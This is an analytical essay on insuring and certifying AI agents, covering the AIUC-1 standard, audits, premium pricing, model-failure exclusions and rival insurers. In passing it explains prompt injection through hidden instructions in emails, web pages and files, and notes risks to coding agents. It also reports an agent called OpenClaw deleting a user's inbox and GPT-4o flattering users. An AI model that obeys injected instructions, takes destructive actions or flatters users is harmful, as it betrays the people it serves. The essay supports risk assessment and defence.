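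Atkinson's account of paper mills is better evidence that the rules worked. Paper mills had been losing far more than other mills, partly because of the long hollow roofs over their machines. The mutuals kept insuring them, but raised the premiums, persuaded owners to rebuild, and set up a separate mutual with paper makers as directors. Atkinson reports that his company had no paper-mill loss above $5,000 over the next decade or so. Because the insurers chose to keep these mills, selection does not easily explain the improvement. Still, he gives no count of the mills or of their earlier fires, and some of the worst mills may have left when premiums rose.

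The boiler evidence has a similar gap, because neither Risteen nor Fitch separates explosions of insured boilers from those of uninsured ones. Hartford's accounts allow a rough estimate for insured boilers. Customers paid annual premiums of one three-hundredth of the sum insured, and a tenth of premiums went to claims. If every explosion had cost the full sum insured, about one insured boiler in 3,000 would have exploded each year. The true rate was probably higher, because many explosions would have cost less. Without a comparable rate for uninsured boilers, the estimate cannot show how many explosions Hartford prevented.

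The number of faults that Hartford's inspectors found does not show how many explosions they prevented. In 1908 they reported 15,878 dangerous defects, about 65 times the average number of explosions recorded each year in the United States and nearby parts of Canada and Mexico. Even allowing for missing records, most of those defects would not have caused an explosion that year. Hartford also condemned 572 boilers, but this made a factory safer only if the owner stopped using the boiler. Otherwise, the danger remained and Hartford no longer insured it. Risteen says owners were almost always willing to listen, but he does not say how many replaced their boilers.

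Fitch makes one comparison with mostly uninsured boilers, those of railroad locomotives, which had a very poor accident record. Locomotives differ too much from factory boilers for the comparison to show much about the effect of insurance. But locomotive boiler explosions began to decline after federal regulators took control of design and inspection. If the regulation caused the decline, inspection can work without an insurer.

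National totals don't show whether inspection reduced explosions either. Recorded explosions in Britain rose from 104 in the 1840s to 483 in the 1860s, although voluntary inspection had begun in between. Bartrip notes in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that better records and wider use of steam explain part of the increase. Many of the boilers that exploded may also never have been inspected.

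Selection could therefore explain most of any gap between insured and uninsured property. The paper mills and the boilers repaired before Hartford would insure them suggest that inspection also prevented some losses, but nobody can tell from these records how many.

### Why the conflict of interest was milder

The factory mutuals had little reason to admit a dangerous mill. They employed no agents or brokers and paid no commissions, so nobody earned money by signing up a risky member. The people who set the rules were also bound by them. Atkinson had been both a director of the mutual and the insurance buyer for seven manufacturing companies. He might have favored lenient rules for those seven, but their premiums would also have helped pay for fires at other badly run mills. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual for the developers of the most capable AI models, and owners of American nuclear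 plants already have a mutual of their own.

A mill fire also hurt the mill's owner directly, whereas an AI agent's mistakes often hurt a customer or a stranger, as in Pellow's case. A mutual of AI companies would have strong reasons to prevent losses its members had to pay for, but much weaker reasons to prevent harm to people who could not successfully sue them.

Hartford was owned by shareholders, not a mutual, and it paid commissions for new business, which could have tempted it to insure bad boilers. But unlike a managing general agent (MGA), it also paid the claims itself. Its inspectors earned the same whether they passed a boiler or condemned it, and a second engineer reviewed their work.

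Its stake in safety was still limited. Early boiler policies covered only property. Later ones covered deaths and injuries but usually paid no more than $5,000 for each death, and for years insurers considered about $5,000 in total coverage per boiler suitable. In 1905 an explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. An insurer with a $5,000 limit would have paid a tiny part of that loss.

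Boiler insurers found out quickly when they were wrong, because a careless inspector could not hide an explosion. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States and killed 259 people, according to Hartford's records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. After an insured boiler exploded, Hartford sent an adjuster to study the wreckage and used his findings to prevent similar accidents. By contrast, a customer may never notice that an AI agent gave bad advice.

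The technology also changed slowly enough for inspectors to learn. Hartford's policies ran for three years, and its inspectors measured a boiler only once, because its dimensions would not change. Mills changed more than boilers, and Atkinson saw owners replace their machinery many times and add electric light, but quarterly visits were frequent enough to keep up with the new rules he and his inspectors made. Trout and colleagues expect past losses to be a much poorer guide to AI agents, so they recommend basing prices partly on tests of how agents perform now.

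## The AIUC-1 standard and how an agent is audited against it

AIUC-1 is meant to supply tests of that kind. A company that wants a certificate shows an outside auditor how it controls its agent, and AIUC attacks the agent to find out whether the controls work. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the auditor returns every year.

### Who wrote the standard

AIUC launched in July 2025. Its founders include Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, who was the first product hire at the AI developer Anthropic. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026. AIUC says it developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (Aguardic, 2026) also lists technical contributors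 from Cisco, Stanford and Anthropic.

AIUC also consults a fast-growing consortium of corporate security chiefs. Schellman, the first firm to audit against AIUC-1, said in an early announcement that the consortium had more than 60 security leaders from Fortune 500 companies. Aguardic counted over 100 in March 2026. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) put the number at more than 250 by August, though AIUC was then drawing members from the Fortune 1000. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium, lists Salesforce, JP Morgan, Oracle and Databricks among the member companies.

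Security chiefs have good reason to want strict rules, because they decide whether their companies may use a vendor's agent and must deal with the consequences if it leaks data. They resemble the insurance underwriters on UL's councils in this way. But some consortium members also work for companies that sell agents, such as Salesforce, and KPMG joined at the same time as it announced its own certificate. UL's councils could also block a label for a particular product, whereas AIUC itself issues the AIUC-1 certificates.

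### What the requirements cover

The standard has six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Aguardic counts 51 requirements and mentions that AIUC merged two of them in the first quarter of 2026. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 in the January 2026 version. The counts agree if 51 was the total before the merger and AIUC folded both requirements into others. Some requirements are mandatory and others optional, so two certified agents may have met different ones.

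Many of the requirements deal with attacks that older security reviews don't cover. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or web page. The agent may follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. AIUC matched its requirements to two public lists of such threats, MITRE's ATLAS and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a software security nonprofit.

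Software companies already give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses how well the company protects the data it handles. Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 Certification Means for AI in Audit* argues that such reports cover the company but not how its agent behaves when someone sends it a malicious prompt or a malformed document. Fieldguide benefits from this argument because it sells a certified agent, but the gap is real, since a company can secure its servers and still sell an agent that issues refunds it shouldn't.

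The requirements also differ in the evidence they need. Aguardic separates requirements that software can enforce automatically from those that need evidence produced by people. A spending cap built into an agent would belong to the first group, and a written plan for handling complaints to the second. The difference matters because a company can write a plan and never follow it. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser warns buyers about this problem in the safety and society domains, where documents alone can satisfy some requirements.

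AIUC's revision for the third quarter of 2026 added material on coding agents, which write and change software, often with permission to run commands on a programmer's computer. An instruction hidden in a file that a coding agent reads could therefore do much more damage than one sent to a chatbot. Trout and colleagues report that researchers have already found a family of attacks on AI developer tools.

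AIUC revises the standard every quarter, which makes certificates harder to compare. Certificates issued in January and September may be based on different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which edition the auditor used. AIUC will usually have revised the standard several times before either certificate comes up for renewal.

### One requirement in detail: hallucinations

Requirement D001, in the reliability domain, concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up and presents as fact, such as the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented. Under item D001.1, a company must provide "code or configuration showing groundedness validation," according to *AI grounding verification* (2026) by Prediction Guard, which sells software for this validation.

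Groundedness validation checks an agent's answer against a trusted source before the agent sends it. Suppose a passenger asks Pellow's agent for a refund on a nonrefundable ticket, and the agent drafts a reply promising $150. The software looks up the airline's refund policy and estimates how well it supports the promise. If the score falls below a threshold set by Pellow, the software blocks the reply, and the agent might try again or pass the conversation to a person.

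The check compares the answer only with the source, so an outdated refund policy would let an outdated promise through. It is also probabilistic, so it will sometimes be wrong. If the agent gives 10,000 answers a day and 100 of them contain an unsupported promise, a check that catches 90% of those would let 10 through. If it also wrongly blocked 2% of the other 9,900 answers, it would hold up 198 good replies. Pellow could lower the threshold to annoy fewer passengers, but more unsupported promises would then get through.

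An auditor who reads the code can confirm that the check exists and that Pellow has switched it on. But someone has to test the agent to find out whether the check catches 90% of false promises or 30%.

AIUC does that testing. KPMG's certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent platform KPMG built, which went through more than 900 technical tests. The tests covered hallucinations, prompt injection, content safety and conversations on high-risk subjects, among other things. In a simple hallucination test, testers ask the agent questions whose correct answers they know, including some that the agent's sources cannot answer, and count the made-up replies.

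KPMG's announcement gives the number of tests but not how many the platform failed or how many failures AIUC would have accepted. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell how reliable a certified agent is. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. If an agent fails a proportion *p* of the time, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent passes all *n* tests, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the rate at which it would have a 5% chance of a perfect score. For 900 tests, that is about one failure in 300, or 33 failures a day for an agent giving 10,000 answers a day. If only 150 of the 900 tests concerned hallucinations, the agent could plausibly give false answers 2% of the time, or 200 times a day.

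These figures are based on the assumption that the tests resemble ordinary use, which they may not. Questions designed to trick an agent are harder than most customers' questions, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower. It could also be higher if customers ask about things the testers did not think of. Either way, the test results would be more useful to a buyer than the certificate alone.

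### From application to certificate

Zeltser's review explains how AIUC and the auditor divide the work.

| Step | Who does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The vendor | Chooses which agent to certify, with which tools and data, and in what setting |
| Gap assessment | The vendor, with or without outside help | Compares its safeguards with the requirements and fixes what is missing |
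| Technical tests | AIUC | Tries to make the agent fail |
| Audit | An accredited auditor, chosen by the vendor | Collects evidence on policies and controls, and writes the report |
| Certificate | AIUC | Decides whether to issue it |
| Retests | AIUC | Repeats technical tests every quarter until the next annual audit |

Companies' announcements can obscure this division. Fieldguide (2026) says that Schellman conducted its certification, which a reader could take to mean that Schellman also tested the agent. The British standards body BSI is more precise in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, where it offers an "Operational Controls Audit" of a company's governance, policies, processes and controls.

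The outside auditor therefore independently assesses how the company manages its agent. The main advantage of AIUC-1 over a SOC 2 report is its evidence of how the agent behaves, but that evidence comes from AIUC, which also sells insurance for certified agents.

Even quarterly retests can come too late. If AIUC had retested Pellow's agent in February, the next retest would have come in May, about two months after the engineers' new instructions led to 3,000 false promises. At the pace Trout and colleagues estimate, the length of the tasks that agents can complete also grows eightfold between annual audits and by almost 70% between quarterly tests, so a safeguard that was adequate for short tasks might not be adequate for longer ones.

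Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He advises buyers to ask for the results of the latest retest as well.

### The auditors and the certified companies

Schellman, which specializes in cybersecurity and compliance, became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. The accounting firm Sensiba later received provisional accreditation while it was going through a witness audit, in which an assessor observes the firm auditing a real client. It announced its full accreditation on November 4 (Sensiba, 2026).

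AIUC accredits these auditors itself. By contrast, a separate organization accredits the bodies that certify companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs SOC 2. Zeltser concludes that AIUC-1 is a "standard" only on AIUC's own authority.

More auditors will give vendors more choice, which could make audits cheaper but also less strict. Zeltser points out that SOC 2 auditors compete for repeat business and that some have damaged SOC 2's credibility by promising "fast and easy" audits. AIUC-1 auditors could be similarly tempted to examine a client's documents less closely. AIUC controls accreditation, so it can discourage lenient audits if it is willing to lose an auditor who brings in customers.

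AIUC-1 gained some outside support in October 2026, when the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. It combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1 for AI agents, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Partners at the accounting firm EisnerAmper helped develop it, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

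The AICPA's involvement should make AIUC-1 more familiar to accountants and to the companies that already ask vendors for SOC 2 reports. Its involvement is weaker evidence that the technical tests work, because accountants know how to gather and check evidence but not necessarily which tests predict an agent's failures. Accounting firms can also earn fees from a new kind of audit.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get a certificate, according to Aguardic. Others include:

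- UiPath, which sells automation software
- Cursor and Lovable, which make coding tools
- Harvey, which serves lawyers
- Fin, a customer-service agent
- Fieldguide, certified in May 2026, and KPMG, in August
- BlackLine, whose software handles companies' finances, in November

Several of these companies announced that they were the first of their kind to be certified: Fieldguide the first AI platform for audit and advisory work, KPMG the first of the Big Four accounting firms, and BlackLine the first "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These announcements suggest that companies value the certificate as a way to stand out, and that most of their competitors still don't have one. So a company that AIUC refused would probably not lose much yet.

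The list cannot show how strict the standard is, because companies announce their certificates and have no reason to announce a failure. For comparison, about half of the products UL tested in 1916 passed. Knowing the pass rate for AIUC-1, and how many companies failed at first and then fixed their agents, would help outsiders judge whether certification changes anything.

### How AIUC-1 compares with other AI standards

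Trout and colleagues prefer standards that base certification on scores in practical tests, because insurers could use the scores when assessing a customer. This favors AIUC's approach, and three of Trout's co-authors, including Kvist and Dattani, work at AIUC. The case for such tests is still sound. The main alternatives do differ from AIUC-1 in how they treat hallucinations, how often they change, and whether they set a passing score.

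AIUC-1 has a requirement specifically for hallucinations, and AIUC tests the agent for them. ISO 42001 instead covers how a company manages AI, including its policies and who is responsible for them. Under ISO 42001, a company could deal with hallucinations by recording them as a risk, putting someone in charge of reducing them, and reviewing the results. An auditor could certify that system without testing the agent.

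The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance with no pass-or-fail test or certificate. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI calls hallucinations "confabulation" and suggests ways to manage them. STAR for AI, a program run by the Cloud Security Alliance, assesses companies against a list of AI security controls. The alliance also helped develop AIUC-1, so STAR for AI and AIUC-1 are not entirely rivals.

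AIUC-1 changes much faster than the ISO and NIST documents. NIST published its framework in January 2023, and ISO 42001 followed that December. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, while AIUC could publish twenty revisions in that time. But the slower process gives experts from many countries a chance to object and gives companies a stable target. A startup can add a requirement within weeks of a new attack, but it can also quietly drop one that its customers dislike.

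Neither ISO 42001 nor the NIST framework sets a score that an agent must reach. AIUC-1 comes closer, because AIUC's tests produce results that could be compared with a passing score. But a buyer can judge an agent's reliability from a certificate only if they know what level of reliability the certificate represents.

Courts may also give more weight to the older documents. Trout and colleagues give an example from cybersecurity, where American courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care usually refer to NIST's cybersecurity framework, which is voluntary guidance, and rarely to the certifiable standard ISO 27001. A vendor therefore cannot assume that a judge will treat an AIUC-1 certificate as proof of reasonable care.

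A company can use several of these standards together. AIUC based parts of AIUC-1 on ISO 42001 and NIST's framework, and KPMG obtained an ISO 42001 certificate shortly before its AIUC-1 certificate. Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both certificates, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO 42001 covers how the company manages AI.

### What a certificate leaves out

The vendor decides which of its agents to certify. When Zeltser reviewed AIUC-1, the standard did not define "AI agent," so the vendor also decided what counted as one. A vendor could therefore certify an assistant that only answers questions and advertise the certificate alongside a riskier product that moves money.

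Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the report refers only to "the agent," he says, the certificate usually will not cover what the buyer uses.

An audited agent may behave differently once a customer installs it. An airline might connect Pellow's agent to an old booking system that the auditor never saw, or let it approve larger refunds. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommended that institutions reach and document a conclusion about each AI deployment that poses a material or high risk. It added that the rules need not prescribe any particular certification. By that reasoning, a bank that buys a certified agent should still assess how the agent works in its own systems.

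An AIUC-1 certificate also does not cover the companies that supply the underlying models, although a change to a model can alter every agent built on it. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. During that week, an agent running on GPT-4o could have become more willing to tell customers what they wanted to hear, even if its vendor had changed nothing. AIUC-1's quarterly tests could have missed the change because it was so brief.

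Backup models create a similar problem. Trout and colleagues note that most companies that build AI applications keep a model from a second provider ready in case the first one fails. During an outage, an agent may therefore depend on a model that AIUC did not test with it.

Finally, testing one agent at a time can miss failures that arise when agents deal with each other. For example, Pellow's agent might negotiate a refund with a passenger's personal agent, and each might respond to the other differently than it would to a person. Trout and colleagues write that current adversarial testing focuses overwhelmingly on single agents. They estimate that no more than fifty people in the world work full-time on studying failures among multiple agents.

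## How a certificate becomes an insurance policy, at AIUC and its rivals

A company whose agent has passed the AIUC-1 audit can buy liability insurance for it through AIUC, but does not have to. Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, describes the certificate and the insurance as related but separate products in *AIUC-1 Explained*. Rajiv Dattani, one of AIUC's founders, seems to expect more demand for the tests than for the insurance. He said in a November 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, that almost every valuable use of AI needs an outside tester, while perhaps only the riskiest uses need insurance.

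The economic case for the bundle weakens if many companies buy only the certificate. AIUC's founders argue that insurance keeps their standard strict, because AIUC earns less when insured agents fail. When a certified but uninsured agent fails, AIUC mainly risks its reputation, as any auditor would.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs (2026) announced on February 11 that it had become the first company with insurance based on AIUC-1. The policy covers its AI voice agents, which handle customer support, sales and scheduling for other businesses. ElevenLabs says the agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories to qualify.

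The policy covers data leaks, unauthorized advice, and hallucinations that cause financial loss, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive. Customers buy coverage for the three to five risks that worry them most. Two vendors could therefore both advertise AIUC insurance when only one had coverage for, say, copyright claims, so a buyer would need to see the policy to know what it covers.

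Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job seekers, also lists reputational damage, intellectual property infringement, and mistaken actions such as a wrong refund or purchase among the losses that AIUC's insurance can cover. Fortune (2025) gives the examples of a sales agent that exposes customers' personal information and a finance assistant that misquotes tax rules.

ElevenLabs' announcement does not name the carrier, the limit or the exclusions. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC advertised limits of up to $50 million when it launched in July 2025, and claimed that "the world's most trusted insurers" stood behind them. ElevenLabs may have bought much less than that maximum.

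Even $50 million of coverage might not be enough for a large company. Trout and colleagues found the same maximum among policies written specifically for AI, and estimate that the biggest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much. They also describe current policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. According to Neely, AIUC's pitch is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage, which is four times the $50 million limit.

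It is also unclear how far the policy protects the businesses that build agents on ElevenLabs' platform. ElevenLabs offers these customers a faster route to their own certificate, so an agent is not certified just because it runs on a certified platform. ElevenLabs claims that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and one customer got a certificate in four weeks for an agent that answers questions about properties. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) says AIUC's coverage is available to both vendors and their customers, but a customer would have to check whether it is named in the vendor's policy.

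ElevenLabs was the first company to buy insurance based on AIUC-1. TBPN Digest calls the policy the first in the world for an AI agent. That is probably too strong, because four months earlier GARP, an association of risk managers, had described a liability policy that the startup Armilla was selling to companies that deploy AI.

### Who pays when an insured agent fails

Partner insurers, not AIUC, pay the claims. Dattani said in November 2025 that AIUC would become a managing general agent (MGA) and rely on established insurers' balance sheets instead of its own. Kvist confirmed in February that traditional insurers held the risk, according to TBPN Digest. Mindgard and Why You Should Join also describe a partner insurer issuing the policy and paying claims.

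The carrier's identity is less certain. Mindgard writes that Beazley "has been named" as one of AIUC's partners, but doesn't say who named it. Beazley is a specialist insurer that works largely through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates fund insurance policies. If Mindgard is right, AIUC has at least some backing from Lloyd's, but neither AIUC's founders in the podcast interview nor ElevenLabs confirmed it.

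AIUC could not bear the largest losses by itself, because the $40 million that Neely reports would not cover one claim for the full $50 million. Neely cites an interview with Kvist on the podcast Latent Space, so the figure seems to come from the company. Neely does not say whether it includes the $15 million that AIUC raised at its launch. Dattani's more general reason for using other companies' money is that a large insurer can hold AI risks more cheaply because it also insures many unrelated things.

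Accounts differ on how AIUC earns money from the insurance. Dattani said insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit they made on its policies, so large losses would leave AIUC with much less or nothing. According to Why You Should Join, most of the money would come from a commission on premiums, which does not depend on losses. AIUC might also receive a contingent commission, a bonus for keeping claims below a target.

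Suppose AIUC brings a carrier $10 million in premiums in one year. It earns a 15% commission, or $1.5 million, and would earn a $500,000 bonus if claims stayed below $6 million. Claims come to $12 million, so AIUC keeps its commission but misses the bonus. The carrier pays the claims and the commission and loses $3.5 million. Under the arrangement Dattani described, AIUC might earn nothing that year, but it would not have to contribute to the claims.

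Kvist added that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. This is a serious threat to a company that wants to sell insurance for many years, but it would probably take effect slowly, because a carrier may need several years of claims to tell bad underwriting from bad luck.

AIUC also earns money from certification, for which the vendor pays a fee every year. Kvist agreed with the interviewer, an investor in AIUC, that the fee starts in five figures and can reach six, depending on the product. The founders did not say that the fee depends on how the agent performs later.

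### From test results to a premium

Insurers usually set prices by studying past claims, but AI agents have produced few. Dattani said companies often absorb losses from AI failures themselves, so insurers may not know about them. He cited a study by the accounting firm EY that found large companies losing around $1 million to such failures and smaller companies losing thousands or tens of thousands.

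AIUC's answer is to use its tests as a substitute for claims. Trout and colleagues set out how this could work in a formula, which they call schematic:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The values in this table are invented.

| Term | What it measures | Where an insurer could get it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cost of one incident | Past incidents, including similar mistakes by people | $20,000 |
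| Probability | Incidents per task | Tests that imitate ordinary use | 1 in 100,000 |
| Exposure | How much the agent does | Usage records | 1 million tasks a year |
| System | Quality of the safeguards | The audit | 0.8 |
| Sector | How costly mistakes are in the industry | The underwriter's judgment | 1.2 |
| Accumulation | Risk that many policyholders lose money at once | Catastrophe models | 1.25 |
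| Profit margin | Share of the premium added for profit | The insurer's target | 20% |

The agent is expected to cause ten incidents a year, at a total cost of $200,000. The three adjustments multiply to 1.2, which raises the expected cost to $240,000. Dividing by 0.8 to allow for the 20% margin gives a premium of $300,000.

If the vendor improves the agent so that it fails 25% less often, the expected cost of incidents falls to $150,000, the adjustments bring it to $180,000, and the premium becomes $225,000. The vendor saves $75,000 a year, which could pay for a five-figure certificate but not one that costs $150,000. A smaller vendor whose agent does 100,000 tasks a year would save only $7,500 on a $30,000 premium. It would have little reason to get certified for the discount alone, though the certificate might still help it win customers.

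The discount for safeguards could also count the same improvement twice. Without the factor of 0.8, the premium in the first example would be $375,000. But if AIUC tested the agent with its safeguards on, the failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would already reflect them. Trout and colleagues intend this factor for features whose effect on losses is hard to measure, so an insurer would have to work out which safeguards the tests already accounted for.

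Trout and colleagues point out that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security, and that nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' reports. They want AI insurers to adjust premiums in the same way, with larger discounts for better safeguards. For example, they think an underwriter should charge less for an agent protected by a system such as CaMeL than for one protected by a filter that looks for malicious instructions. The filter may miss an instruction that an attacker has worded cleverly. CaMeL separates the agent's instructions from the material it reads, so text on a web page cannot take over the agent.

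The formula has no separate term for inspection, commissions or handling claims, so the margin must cover them or the insurer must add them. In the example above, expected claims are 64% of the premium before any allowance for accumulation. At Hartford, whose premiums also paid for inspections, claims were about a tenth of the premium.

#### How much the tests can tell an underwriter

The failure rate is the hardest number to get from tests. ElevenLabs does not give its agents' pass rate, but even if they passed all 5,835 tests, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,945, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to KPMG's tests. That is about 51 times the rate in the example and, with everything else unchanged, would mean a premium of more than $15 million. An insurer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to be confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000.

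Real premiums do not have to be that high, because most failures never lead to a claim. A caller may notice the mistake, or lose too little to complain. So an insurer has to estimate how many failed tests correspond to one claim, and it can learn that only from actual claims. Kvist told TBPN Digest that he expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects this data.

Tests are more useful for comparing vendors. If two customer-service agents take the same tests and one fails half as often, an insurer has good reason to charge that agent's vendor less, even without knowing how often either agent will cause a claim. Pricing this way would reduce adverse selection.

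An underwriter still needs more than a certificate to set a price. Trout and colleagues compare a certified agent that trades on behalf of a brokerage with one that summarizes documents inside a law firm. The two could run on the same model with the same safeguards, but a mistake by the trading agent could cost far more. So an underwriter also has to ask what the agent does, whether it acts or only recommends, and who supervises it. AIUC has experimented with certifying an agent as installed at a particular customer, such as a bank with its own support policies, which would give an underwriter more relevant evidence.

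One question Trout and colleagues suggest concerns the "rule of two," which says that an agent should have no more than two of three powers: to read material from untrusted sources, to see private data, and to communicate with outsiders or make important changes. Pellow's agent has all three, because it reads passengers' messages, looks up their bookings and issues refunds. A passenger who tricked it could get both money and other people's travel plans. An underwriter might charge Pellow more, or require a person to approve every refund.

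### Why carriers exclude failures of the underlying model

An insurer can survive many separate losses if they do not all happen at once. Suppose it insures 1,000 vendors like Pellow, and each pays $60,000 a year, so it collects $60 million. In a normal year, 50 vendors each have a $400,000 claim, and the insurer pays out $20 million. But 300 of the vendors rent the same language model. If a faulty update to that model causes a $400,000 claim for each of them, the insurer owes $120 million, twice its annual premiums. It cannot solve this by selling more policies, because many of the new customers would rent the same model.

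Because of this accumulation risk, Trout and colleagues recommend an exclusion for hallucinations, outages and systemic defects in the model. They argue that no single vendor can control these failures, and they expect the losses to need separate coverage, possibly from a dedicated pool.

The recommendation is awkward for AIUC, which advertises coverage for hallucinations. A language model produces every false answer, so a carrier could argue that almost any hallucination is a failure of the model. The coverage would then apply only if the vendor had also made a mistake, such as giving the agent an outdated refund policy or switching off a check. ElevenLabs does not state whether its policy contains this exclusion. A company buying hallucination coverage should find out, because the policy may exclude the most common cause.

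The exclusion also leaves the vendor with a loss it may be unable to pass on. Standard terms like OpenAI's cap liability at a year's payments, so Pellow could recover little from the model's developer. If Pellow had promised its own customers more than that, it would have to pay the difference itself.

#### What the logs have to show

Trout and colleagues admit that the exclusion is easier to write than to apply. Without good logs, it is often impossible to tell a model's hallucination from a vendor's configuration error. In that case, they write, the exclusion only moves the uncertainty into the claims process. Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, independently describes the same difficulty. After an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. Li blames thin records and agents' capacity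 to behave differently each time.

For Pellow's 3,000 false refund promises, useful logs would record the model version, the agent's instructions at the time, each passenger's message, the part of the refund policy the agent looked up, and its reply. Investigators could run the same conversations with the old instructions and the same model. If the false promises mostly disappeared, the new instructions would be the likely cause. If they continued, and had begun on the day the developer updated its model, the update would be the more likely cause. Investigators would need to repeat each conversation many times because the answers vary, and the test would not work if the developer had already withdrawn the old version of the model.

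Often a faulty model and Pellow's bad instructions will both contribute, and fixing either might have prevented the loss. The policy therefore has to specify whether a claim fails when the model was only partly to blame.

A standard can help by requiring the logs before anything goes wrong. An auditor can check that they are complete and that the vendor cannot alter them. The second check matters because Pellow would keep the records that determine whether it gets paid, and would lose its claim if they showed the model was at fault. Trout and colleagues hope that model developers will eventually supply some of the evidence directly, such as which version a customer used and which tools its agent called. The developers would not be neutral either, since the same records could support a lawsuit against them.

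#### One loss or three thousand

Insurers also need to decide which losses to count together. Pellow must pay the first $50,000 of any claim. If the 3,000 promises count as one loss of $450,000, its insurer pays $400,000. If each $150 refund counts as a separate loss, the insurer pays nothing, because each is below $50,000.

Policies deal with this through aggregation clauses, which state when related losses count as one. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts often look at whether losses happened close together in time and place, but that helps little when one agent gives the same wrong answer to customers around the world. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify which connections make losses count as one, for instance by stating whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset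 are a single loss. Grouping losses does not always help the vendor. If each of 3,000 losses exceeded the deductible, counting them as one could mean that a single limit applied to all of them.

### Rival insurers

AIUC's rivals also sell insurance for AI, but they do not all combine it with a standard and an audit.

| Seller | Who writes the standard | Who tests the AI system | Who pays claims |
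|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | AIUC | AIUC, with an outside auditor for policies and controls | Partner carriers, reportedly including Beazley |
| Armilla | Armilla reportedly publishes its own underwriting criteria | Unclear | Insurers at Lloyd's, including Chaucer |
| Testudo | No standard tied to the policy | Nobody, if the policy comes without lengthy audits as planned | Apollo, Atrium and QBE |

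Armilla is probably the rival most like AIUC. It sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's and names Chaucer as its underwriter there. Its liability policy covers inaccurate answers, poor performance and the actions of autonomous agents, according to Reinsurance News.

Armilla also sells a performance guarantee, which GARP describes as a contract for AI vendors that a group of reinsurers backs. Unlike liability insurance, a guarantee can pay without anyone suing. If Pellow guaranteed that its agent would answer 95% of questions correctly and the airline measured 90%, the guarantee could pay even if no passenger had complained. Somebody has to measure the agent's performance before Armilla sells such a guarantee, so Armilla has a strong reason to test. Trout and colleagues expect guarantees of this kind to become a smaller part of the market.

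Armilla and Chaucer offer a cyber policy with a limit of $10 million and a separate AI policy with a limit of $25 million or more, as Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* reports. The two policies come with rules, agreed in advance, for dividing a loss between them. The rules are meant to prevent disputes between insurers. For example, if a hidden instruction made an agent leak customers' data, the two insurers might otherwise argue over whether it was a cyberattack or an AI failure.

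Whether Armilla sells a true bundle depends on what it publishes. AgentInsured, an anonymous website, reports that Armilla has published its own underwriting criteria. Insurers use underwriting criteria to decide which customers to accept. Armilla's would work like AIUC-1 only if they were specific enough for an outsider to check, and if companies that met them received a certificate they could show to buyers.

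Testudo sells insurance without the rest of the bundle. According to Atrium, one of its backers, Testudo covers each customer for up to $9.25 million, and Apollo and QBE also provide capital. Because Testudo promises to avoid lengthy audits, its insurance is easier to buy than AIUC's, but it has less evidence about how each customer's AI behaves. The AI users it first planned to insure may have little access to their vendors' systems, which would make a detailed technical audit harder.

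QBE's involvement suggests that carriers have not settled on one approach. Four of its employees are among Trout's co-authors on a paper that urges underwriters to require regular technical tests, while QBE backs Testudo. The co-authors do not speak for their employers, and a large carrier can reasonably try both approaches. But this means a vendor who dislikes AIUC's audit may find another policy backed by equally respectable insurers.

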